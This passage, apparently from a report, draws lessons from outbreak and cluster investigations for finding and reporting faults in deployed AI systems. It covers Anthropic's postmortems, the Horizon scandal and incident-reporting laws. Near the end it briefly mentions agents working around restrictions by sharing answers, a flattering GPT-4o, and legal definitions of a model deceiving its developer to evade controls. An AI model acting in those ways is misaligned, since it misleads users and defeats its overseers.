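Investigators interviewed 116 guests after a company's holiday banquet in Virginia in 2003 and found that 57 had a stomach illness that met the case definition. They traced the illness to the beef. Of the 81 guests who had eaten it, 53 fell ill (65%), compared with 4 of the 35 who had not (11%). Beef eaters were therefore 5.7 times as likely to fall ill, a much higher ratio than for any other dish. Guests who ate the potatoes, for example, fell ill at almost the same rate as those who did not.

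The well guests matter as much as the ill ones here. Of the 56 patients whose answer about potatoes was clear, 39 had eaten them, but so had most of the healthy guests. A list of patients alone would have made the potatoes look suspicious.

Often nobody has a complete guest list, so investigators choose a comparison group of healthy people from the same population and ask them and the patients what they did. CDC describes a botulism outbreak in Illinois that took three such comparisons. Patients were more likely than the general public to have eaten at a certain restaurant. Among the restaurant's customers, patients were more likely to have ordered a meat and cheese sandwich. Among people who ate the sandwich, those who stayed healthy were more likely to have avoided the onions. A laboratory found the bacteria in a pan of leftover onions. A software team could narrow down a fault in the same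 way, from one model to one platform and then to one group of servers.

### The vaping outbreak of 2019

On 10 July 2019, Wisconsin's health department learned of five previously healthy teenagers with severe lung injuries who had all used e-cigarettes, according to Pray, Atti and colleagues (2020) in *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients*. Similar cases soon appeared elsewhere. There was no test for the injury, so CDC had to define it mostly by ruling out other causes. *CT features of electronic-cigarette or vaping-associated lung injury (EVALI)* lists the criteria: the patient had vaped within 90 days before symptoms began and had abnormal areas on a lung scan, no infection and no other plausible diagnosis. A case was "probable" if doctors had not finished testing for infections, or had found one but thought it too mild to explain the damage.

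This definition included only people who had vaped, so the investigators could not use the case count to test whether vaping was the cause. They could still ask which products were involved.

*E-cigarette Product Use, or Vaping, Among Persons with Associated Lung Injury* (Ghinai, Pray and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 86 of the 127 patients known in Illinois and Wisconsin. Those interviewed had used 234 products under 87 brand names, and no brand was common to all of them. But 87% had vaped THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, mostly from prefilled cartridges that they got from friends or dealers. About two-thirds named the brand Dank Vapes, but this did not identify a single manufacturer, because anyone could buy the packaging online and fill it.

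Eleven patients said they had vaped only nicotine, which seemed to count against THC as the cause. But THC was illegal in both states, and five of eight Wisconsin patients who at first denied using it had in fact used it. People who complain about a chatbot may also leave out the embarrassing part of the conversation, so investigators should read the transcript where possible.

Pray and colleagues described eight patients in three groups of friends. Some had bought the same brands from the same dealers for up to a year without trouble, yet all eight fell ill between 18 June and 21 July, which suggested that the contents of the cartridges had changed. *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* reports that Minnesota's laboratory found vitamin E acetate, an oil that sellers can use to thicken THC, in products that police seized in 2019 but not in the few it tested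 from 2018.

In November, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak* that the oil had reached the patients' lungs. They found it in lung fluid from all 29 patients they tested, and found none of the other suspected oils. They noted that the evidence still lacked samples from healthy people and experiments on animals.

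*Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* summarises a comparison in which 48 of 51 patients with vaping-related lung injury had vitamin E acetate, an oil, in their lungs and none of 99 other people did. The 99 were people who had never smoked, cigarette smokers and people who vaped only nicotine. Healthy people who vaped THC would have been a better comparison, because anything else found only in THC cartridges could have produced the same difference. Even so, the change in the cartridges' contents and the absence of other oils make vitamin E acetate by far the most likely cause, and mice that inhaled it developed fat-filled immune cells in their lungs.

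The oil may not explain every case. *Analysis of Cannabinoid-Containing Fluids in Illicit Vaping Cartridges* reports that by December 2019 New York's laboratory had found it in only 69% of the THC fluids it had from patients. Patients often used several cartridges, so finding one without the oil doesn't rule the oil out as the cause. But more than a year after the first reports, Belok, Parikh and colleagues still considered it unknown how the injury develops, in *E-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury* (2020).

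Emergency visits peaked in September and then fell, before investigators had identified the oil in the lung samples. *EVALI* attributes the fall to several things at once, including public warnings, police action and the removal of vitamin E acetate from some products, so the decline can't show which of them worked. By February 2020, CDC had counted 2,807 patients who had been hospitalized or had died, including 68 confirmed deaths.

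### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. The company could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It eventually found three faults in the computer systems that run the models, rather than in the models themselves. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults.

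| Fault | Effect | Models and dates | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers in general | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | New routing from 4 September |
| A faulty setting gave high probabilities to unsuitable words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Removed on 2 September |
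| A change exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes went missing | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, from 25 or 26 August | Removed for Haiku on 4 September, for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later for Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4's requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

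The complaints looked contradictory partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, later ones in the same exchange usually did too. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server and each user sends 50. If every request were routed independently, a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would get many. If each user always stayed on one server, 0.8% of users would get only bad answers and the rest would get none. Real routing was somewhere in between, so one programmer could truthfully say that Claude had become useless while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

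The other two faults added different symptoms, on different models, from late August. An analyst who grouped all the complaints under "Claude got worse" would have seen a problem with no clear start and no consistent symptoms.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still get full marks. Scores also vary by chance, by nearly two percentage points if a model answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly. If 1% of the questions had gone to faulty servers that spoiled half of the otherwise correct answers, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 points. Anthropic also did not continuously test the systems serving real users, so its tests could miss a routing error there. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change, because such changes were routine.

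Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it made the investigation harder because engineers could not see many of the examples they needed.

Engineers finally separated the faults using more specific evidence. Anthropic credits users' descriptions of particular changes, examples of odd behaviour, and patterns across different uses. Thai characters in an English answer make an almost perfect case definition, because hardly anything else produces them. The compiler bug was much harder to trace. It appeared only with some models and some sizes of batch (the group of requests a chip handles together), and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed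 the underlying problem. They isolated the bug in a small piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on Google's AI chips. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between beef eaters and everyone else, but the engineers could repeat it at will.

Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there as a precaution. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, it announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. Outsiders can't check the percentages in this account, which comes entirely from Anthropic. The company was also defending itself against suspicions that it had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power.

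### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

In a similar case the following spring, user complaints were loud enough by mid-April for Fortune to report them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). About ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the time Claude Code spent thinking by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Answers had been slightly worse in its tests, but users minded more than it expected, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour's break. A bug made the feature repeat the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, which left Claude without a record of why it was doing things.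 Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April they added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding, and they removed it four days later.

The forgetting bug also used up people's usage allowances faster, which Anthropic thinks caused a separate set of complaints. Clusters and causes therefore don't always match one to one, since three causes can produce a single cluster and one of them can also produce a second.

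At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the forgetting bug in most of Anthropic's own tests, and engineers took more than a week to find it. To investigate the short-answer instruction, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic thanked the users who had submitted feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce, and said these users had made the repairs possible.

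By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in effect on 14 April, the day of Nolan's article, because the first two had already been undone and the third had not yet been made. Some users may not yet have installed the corrected program, and others were presumably describing problems from earlier weeks. An operator who counted complaints by arrival date could easily have concluded that its repairs had failed.

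### Has the model really got worse?

Since at least 2023, users have accused companies of secretly weakening their chatbots. The two post-mortems show that such complaints can be right, but they don't show how often, because a company that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish a post-mortem.

Chance alone will convince many users that an assistant has gotten worse. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90% of tasks and never changes. About 23% of its users will see ten successes in a row followed by at least one failure in the next ten, and some of them will feel sure that it used to be better. People also give an assistant harder work as they come to trust it, and they stop being impressed by what it does well.

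Tests can mislead as well. In July 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% within three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could tell primes from other numbers. This large change in behaviour was a problem for anyone relying on the model, but it did not reflect a change in ability.

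The best check is to run a saved set of tasks on the old and new versions and have people or software grade the answers with the version labels hidden. An operator would need a separate set of about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, but fewer if both versions run the same tasks.

The test must also cover the whole product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the problems in spring 2026 came from the program around the models, not the models themselves. They did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the models directly. Anyone who reran old prompts through the API would have found Claude as good as ever and wrongly dismissed the complaints.

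An investigator without access to an old version can look at how the complaints are spread over time and across versions and platforms. A real fault usually starts on a particular date and is worse on some versions or platforms, while disappointment should build up gradually and affect versions that nobody has changed. A fault like the sticky routing, which began small and affected scattered users, could still be mistaken for disappointment.

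### Clusters that lead nowhere

Investigations of suspected cancer clusters have rarely found a cause, which is a reason not to expect too much from similar investigations of AI systems. In 2012, Michael Goodman and colleagues reviewed 428 American investigations of suspected clusters since 1990, which covered 567 cancers of concern. Investigators had confirmed an increase for 72 of these, or 13%. They linked three to a suspected exposure, and only one investigation found a clear cause.

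CDC gives the example of four adults with cancer in one neighbourhood. This may be a normal number for the population, even though it alarms the neighbours, and among many neighbourhoods a few will have more by chance.

A chance cluster looks even more striking when people draw its boundary after seeing the cases. In a disease cluster, for example, they might choose the four streets where the patients live and the three years in which the patients fell ill, and leave out the healthy streets nearby. Statisticians compare this to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. An analyst makes the same mistake if they notice six odd complaints and then define the cluster as Portuguese speakers who used phones on a Tuesday. The analyst can avoid this by using the first complaints only to form a suspicion, writing down the boundary, and testing it on the next week's conversations.

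Causes are much easier to trace in software than in cancer. An operator's logs can record which version answered each question and when, to the second, whereas a tumour may appear decades after its cause, when the patient has moved house and forgotten the exposure. An operator can also return a random half of its users to the old version, while a health department can't give half a town its old water back. If phantom bookings fall from 15 a week to one in that half and stay at 15 in the other, the new version is almost certainly responsible. This is stronger evidence than a fall after a complete rollback, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o, because publicity and the season affect both halves equally.

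These advantages are smaller when the harm develops slowly, as with delusions. Investigating it is then more like investigating cancer than finding a bug, because rerunning a conversation doesn't show what it did to the person. Outsiders are at a further disadvantage because they usually can't see the logs or run a version the company has withdrawn.

### How much evidence is enough to act on?

A simple rule is to act when the probability that the suspected cause is real, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, outweighs the downsides of acting.

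Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new version causes phantom bookings, and the investigation will take two weeks. If it does cause them, users will miss 20,000 appointments in that time, costing them $40 each, or $800,000 in total. The expected harm is a quarter of that, $200,000. If restoring the old version costs $100,000, the operator should restore it now, and should do so whenever the probability is above 12.5%.

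At a probability of 10%, the expected harm is only $80,000, so a rollback is too expensive, but a cheaper measure may be worthwhile. For example, a message telling users to confirm their bookings might cost $5,000 and prevent a quarter of the missed appointments, which would reduce the expected harm by $20,000. If engineers could settle the question in a day, waiting is probably better even at a probability of 25%, because the expected harm from a day's delay is about $14,000.

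CDC's handling of the vaping outbreak fits this reasoning. In early October 2019, while the cause was still unknown, it recommended that people consider not vaping, especially products containing THC. People were dying and the advice was easy to give, but it carried a risk that people who had switched from cigarettes to vaping would go back to smoking. CDC later added a warning against doing so. Anthropic's decision about Sonnet 4 was easier, because removing an unproven fault meant losing only a little efficiency.

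The weak point is that all the numbers are guesses, usually the operator's. The operator pays for the rollback while its users miss the appointments, so an operator that counted only its own losses would wait too long to roll back.

Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* summarises a *Science* article in which Nathan Matias, who studies digital platforms, and the psychologist Amy Orben make a broader case for acting early. They argue that digital products behave differently for each person, so laboratory tests and population surveys can miss harm to small groups. Companies release products to millions of people with little safety testing and then control the data that researchers need. Waiting for conclusive evidence therefore favours the companies, and people with urgent problems come to see science as an obstacle.

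Matias and Orben propose a public "bad if true" list, an idea borrowed from chemical regulation. This central list would record early evidence of severe incidents before anyone had confirmed the harm. Entries would move up, down or off the list as more evidence came in. Researchers could use the list to choose what to study, and companies could start designing solutions before a regulator required them.

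Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, supports the idea and wants to collect the public's reports for such a list. It admits that when it moves fast, critics accuse it of overreacting or lacking rigour. This criticism applies less to the list, because an entry doesn't ban a product or change the standard of proof for firm conclusions. But a public entry could still damage the reputation of a harmless product, and a competitor could try to get one listed. News of an entry would also prompt more reports, which might be mistaken for confirmation.

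A list ranked by severity would put the wildest claims at the top if it gave too little weight to probability, because an accusation can be terrible if true and have almost no evidence behind it. If digital harms turn out to be like cancer clusters, investigators will never find a cause for most entries, so they would also need a rule for when to stop looking.

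## Who should watch, and what does the law require?

Whoever monitors an AI system needs to have the data, be able to act on the results and want to know them, but often no single organisation meets all three conditions. In 2025 NIST, the US agency for technical standards, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept asking who should do the monitoring and who should fix what it finds, and lists both as open questions.

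### What each watcher can see and do

| Watcher | Data it holds | Power to act | Reasons to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations, update dates, numbers of users | Can change or withdraw the system | Lawsuits, lost sales, delayed releases |
| Deploying organisation, such as a hospital or bank | Outcomes for its own patients or customers, corrections by its staff | Can restrict or stop its own use | It chose the product and may share the blame |
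| Regulator | Complaints about many companies, records it can demand | Can order repairs or recalls and impose fines | Reports may show that its own supervision failed |
| Independent body, such as a charity or university | What people choose to send it | Can publish findings or support a lawsuit | Dependence on funders, fear of being sued |

The developer has the best data on what its system did and when the system changed, but it often doesn't know what happened afterwards. If an AI tool leaves a symptom out of a patient's notes, the hospital may discover the mistake weeks later, but the developer sees only a well-written note.

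Hospitals and other deploying organisations can connect the two. In the earlier example of a tool that makes mistakes about pregnancy complications, Dai and colleagues imagine that the hospital collects clinicians' comments and corrections. It can then warn its maternity staff at once and send the evidence to the developer. But each hospital sees only its own cases. If twenty hospitals each had three bad notes, each would see only a minor nuisance, although there would be sixty bad notes in total. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that employers also can't see what their staff do with AI on personal accounts.

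A regulator could combine the twenty hospitals' reports and demand the developer's records, but it usually hears about problems late. Wei and Heim (2026) warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation.

Independent bodies have the least access but can sometimes collect their own data. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study had led it to change anything. FairFare, which collects drivers' pay records from ride-hailing apps, had more success. Its statistics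 helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. But many such projects end when their funding runs out. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for drivers that no longer exists.

Open-weight AI models have no central operator. Anyone can download one and run it privately, so no company holds the conversations and nobody can recall the copies. Complaints and outcomes are then almost the only evidence of failures.

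### Horizon and the cost of fixing faults one at a time

The British Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but it shows how badly an operator can handle a cluster. Fujitsu built Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, found they had less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office made them pay the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself brought.

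Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff told them nobody else was having this trouble. Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers were logging faults and correcting individual accounts.

In October 2015 the Post Office branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet when the screen froze. The subpostmaster pressed Enter several times, the Horizon accounting system recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 such events at 88 branches since 2010, most of which staff or subpostmasters had corrected one at a time. With about two events a month across more than 11,000 branches, no subpostmaster could have seen a pattern. Fujitsu could have found it by searching its records, but it had not done so during those five years.

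The Post Office also had strong reasons not to look. In 2010 one of its managers, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that it would have to halt its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system.

People outside the Post Office connected the cases. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and a group led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, later brought a High Court case with 555 claimants. In December 2019 the judge found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions.

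Horizon is an extreme case, because the operator was also the creditor and the prosecutor. An AI company does not normally profit when a user reports a fault, but its well-meaning support staff can still make the same mistake. If they apologise for each phantom booking, rebook the appointment and close the ticket, they help every customer, but nobody counts how many phantom bookings were reported.

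### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system meant to prevent this, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People affected by one particular AI system report their experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. Certain results lead the administrator to take action.

Covering only one system gives the administrator something definite to change or investigate. A company can't learn what to repair from a rise in entries in a public incident database, because the database covers every AI system. Clio covers only Claude, but it analyses all kinds of conversations instead of starting with the ones people considered harmful.

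Anyone affected may report a failure, including people who have never used the system. For a loan algorithm, this means all applicants. For ChatGPT, it could include users' relatives, who were the first to describe many of the delusions.

The response to a failure depends on who runs the monitoring scheme. A developer could restore an earlier version of the system, a hospital could tell its doctors when not to use a tool, and a campaign group could gather evidence for a discrimination case. Each commits beforehand to respond to certain results, which makes those results harder to ignore.

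An operator can't easily make that commitment for an unforeseen failure, because nobody can specify the right response to a problem they haven't imagined. It can still decide on a procedure, such as having someone outside the product team read the five strongest clusters every day, requiring a written answer to each within a week, and naming the person who may order a rollback at night or at the weekend.

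Administrators also have to decide what to show the public. If people can see that others have reported the same problem, they may be more willing to report it themselves. But they may also start to interpret vague experiences in the same way, and a cluster of reports could then grow partly because it was published. One solution is to publish clusters only after checking them, and to analyse reports from before and after publication separately.

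Dai and colleagues also make a political argument, that users of a deployed AI system should be able to object to it together, much as people in a democracy can withdraw their consent from a government already in power. Attempts to make AI more democratic have mostly asked the public, before a model's release, what rules it should follow. The comparison with government is only partly convincing, because a government that loses an election has to leave, while a company can ignore the complaints it collects. Reporting therefore gives people real influence only if someone with power is obliged to respond.

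As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so their best evidence comes from other fields.

### Vaccine reports and complaints about banks

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is their main example of a system that looks for patterns. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run it, and anyone can report an illness that follows a vaccination. Staff look for vaccines with more reports of an illness than expected, as in the myocarditis case described earlier.

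The agencies acted on such reports in 1999. About ten months after the first rotavirus vaccine went on sale, VAERS had received 15 reports of babies with intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. This did not clearly exceed the 14 to 16 cases that CDC estimated would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination, given the number of doses. But VAERS receives only some of the cases that occur, and most of the babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine in July and began a larger study, which found a greatly increased risk soon after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Staff already knew this side effect was possible because of signs in the trials before approval.

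For contrast, Dai and colleagues describe the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates banks and lenders. The bureau sends each complaint to the company and requires a reply. Dai and colleagues say the bureau doesn't analyse the complaints itself, and they know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by the database as a whole. They regard this as a choice about how to run the system, since outside researchers have found troubling trends in the same data. Bastani and colleagues, for example, applied a topic model to the complaint text in 2019.

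The bureau, by contrast, says on its website that it uses complaints to supervise companies, enforce the law and write rules. The law also requires it to send Congress an annual analysis of them. In January 2022 it published a study of complaints about the three big American credit-reporting companies, and found that the share in which the companies reported giving any relief had fallen from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021.

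Dai and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast, but the two systems do differ. A person who complains to the bureau can expect an answer from the company, while the bureau decides whether to look for patterns. Someone who reports to VAERS mostly contributes to a search for patterns and may get no personal reply. A system for AI complaints should probably both reply to people and search for patterns, because people who never get a reply have little reason to write again, and replying without searching would repeat the mistake made with Horizon.

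### Flaw reports from outside researchers

One person can demonstrate some failures on their own, without a cluster of complaints. In 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it sometimes output text from its training data, including people's contact details. The example was reproducible, so OpenAI could act on it without waiting for complaints.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to make such reports easier. The first is a standard report form. The second is a programme at each developer, which would accept reports of many kinds of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The third is a central office that passes reports to every company whose models might share the flaw. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security holes. But AI companies' terms of use may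 forbid the testing a researcher needs to do, and a bug bounty (a reward for finding faults) may not cover harmful advice from a model.

Participants in the NIST workshops did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a security hole. A central office would solve that for researchers but would help ordinary users less, who often can't reproduce what happened or tell whether it was a fault. Dai and colleagues consider flaw disclosure a useful starting point, but note that it normally aims to resolve each report separately.

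### What other industries have learned about reporting

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that reporting systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because the two require different rules. People report their own mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but someone who has suffered harm may want the person responsible to be punished. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

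Aviation has a widely admired system for learning from dangerous situations. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator can't use the reports against the people who sent them, except in certain cases. NASA has no power over airlines, which helps people trust it. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

It has not been easy to copy. NASA also runs a version for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be similarly reluctant, because they compete fiercely and share little technical information. Their staff also seldom have unions, which help to run another of aviation's reporting programmes.

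Most incidents that offer lessons are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that required reports only of serious harm would therefore have covered fewer than 1% of those incidents.

Pesticides may be a closer parallel to AI than aircraft are, because the people they harm are more varied. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government departments all report cases. Wei and Heim recommend several connected reporting channels for AI, but warn against creating too many. American cybersecurity has at least 45 reporting requirements under 22 federal agencies, and some duplicate one another, which makes the data hard to combine.

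### The European Union's rules

By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. In China, for example, companies must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content.

The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on the providers (usually the developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit decisions or medical devices. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This allows open-ended monitoring but does not require it. A provider that tracked accuracy and a few known risks could probably comply without looking for unexpected patterns.

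The European Commission, the EU's executive, was originally going to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the Act, made the template voluntary and gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish it with guidance. In that guidance, the Commission could recommend searches without fixed categories, but providers could ignore the recommendation.

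Under Article 73, a provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises such products. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

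The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law.

These categories are defined by results rather than causes, so an unforeseen fault that kills someone counts even if nobody had written a category for it. But harm that is mild for each person doesn't count, however many people it affects, unless it breaches their fundamental rights. The need for a likely link is another obstacle, because the first case of a new failure may look like an accident or an ordinary illness. The link may become apparent only when someone compares that case with others.

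It is unclear whether these duties already apply. The European Union postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But it postponed only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, therefore treats both articles as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. A provider could reply that it has no high-risk system yet, because the article defining such systems is in one of the postponed sections.

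The guidance is also unfinished. In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents, along with a reporting form, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. After the postponement, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft.

Under Article 85 of the Act, members of the public can complain to the national authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act's rules. A person who has suffered an unfamiliar kind of harm may not know which rule, if any, applies. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't require it to search them for patterns.

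Dividing complaints among the EU's 27 countries could hide a pattern, just as dividing them among categories does. Thirty similar complaints, spread evenly, would come to about one per country. The 2026 changes partly solve this by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, and it can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. A hospital that uses such a model in its own work generally remains under national supervision, so similar complaints could still be split between the AI Office and national authorities.

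### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

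The code's list of serious incidents is similar to Article 73's, but it adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including model theft, and expressly includes harm to mental health. A company must send a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. This lets a company report before it understands the cause, which Wei and Heim also recommend for severe incidents.

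The code comes closer to requiring open-ended monitoring than the other European and American rules described here. It suggests that companies find incidents by reviewing news, social media, research and incident databases, and by telling users and others how to report them. Its examples of monitoring after release include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums for patterns of use.

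However, this monitoring is only meant to show whether a model poses "systemic" risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. The code names four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider whether there are others. But an assistant that gave bad advice to a few thousand Portuguese speakers would probably not count as a systemic risk, and nothing in the code would require the company to look for the problem.

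### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier" developers, which train models using more than a specified, very large amount of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

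It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

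California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as help with making weapons or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate deaths through bad medical advice would probably not qualify, because the deaths would not be a single incident and bad advice is not one of the specified dangers.

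New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This deadline is shorter than California's, but it will cover an unforeseen failure only if the failure meets the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

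| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Would anyone report or search for a harm outside the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Listed serious results, whatever the cause | 2 to 15 days | No report; monitoring under Article 72 might find it |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | Similar results, plus cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report | No report; a search only for large-scale risks |
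| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may report | Four kinds of critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Neither |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Neither |

The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have met California's definition. The EU code would have required OpenAI to report it only if the company had connected the flattery with a death or other serious harm. Individual suicides or psychotic breakdowns could count under the code if a chatbot probably contributed, and the AI Office could then compare reports from several companies. Such comparisons would have been useful in spring 2025, when accounts of delusions were scattered.

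The agents' message boards are harder to classify. The agents worked around restrictions, but OpenAI could argue that sharing answers on a wiki did not materially increase a catastrophic risk. The regulator learned of phantom braking through complaints and knew of no crashes, so a duty to report only crashes would have produced no reports.

Companies also have an incentive to read definitions narrowly. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that denied a fault was related to safety when the regulator asked for documents, including one that later recalled cars for the same fault. They also cite Kesari (2023) on state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report thefts. Companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, possibly because companies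 took more care.

### What official guidance recommends

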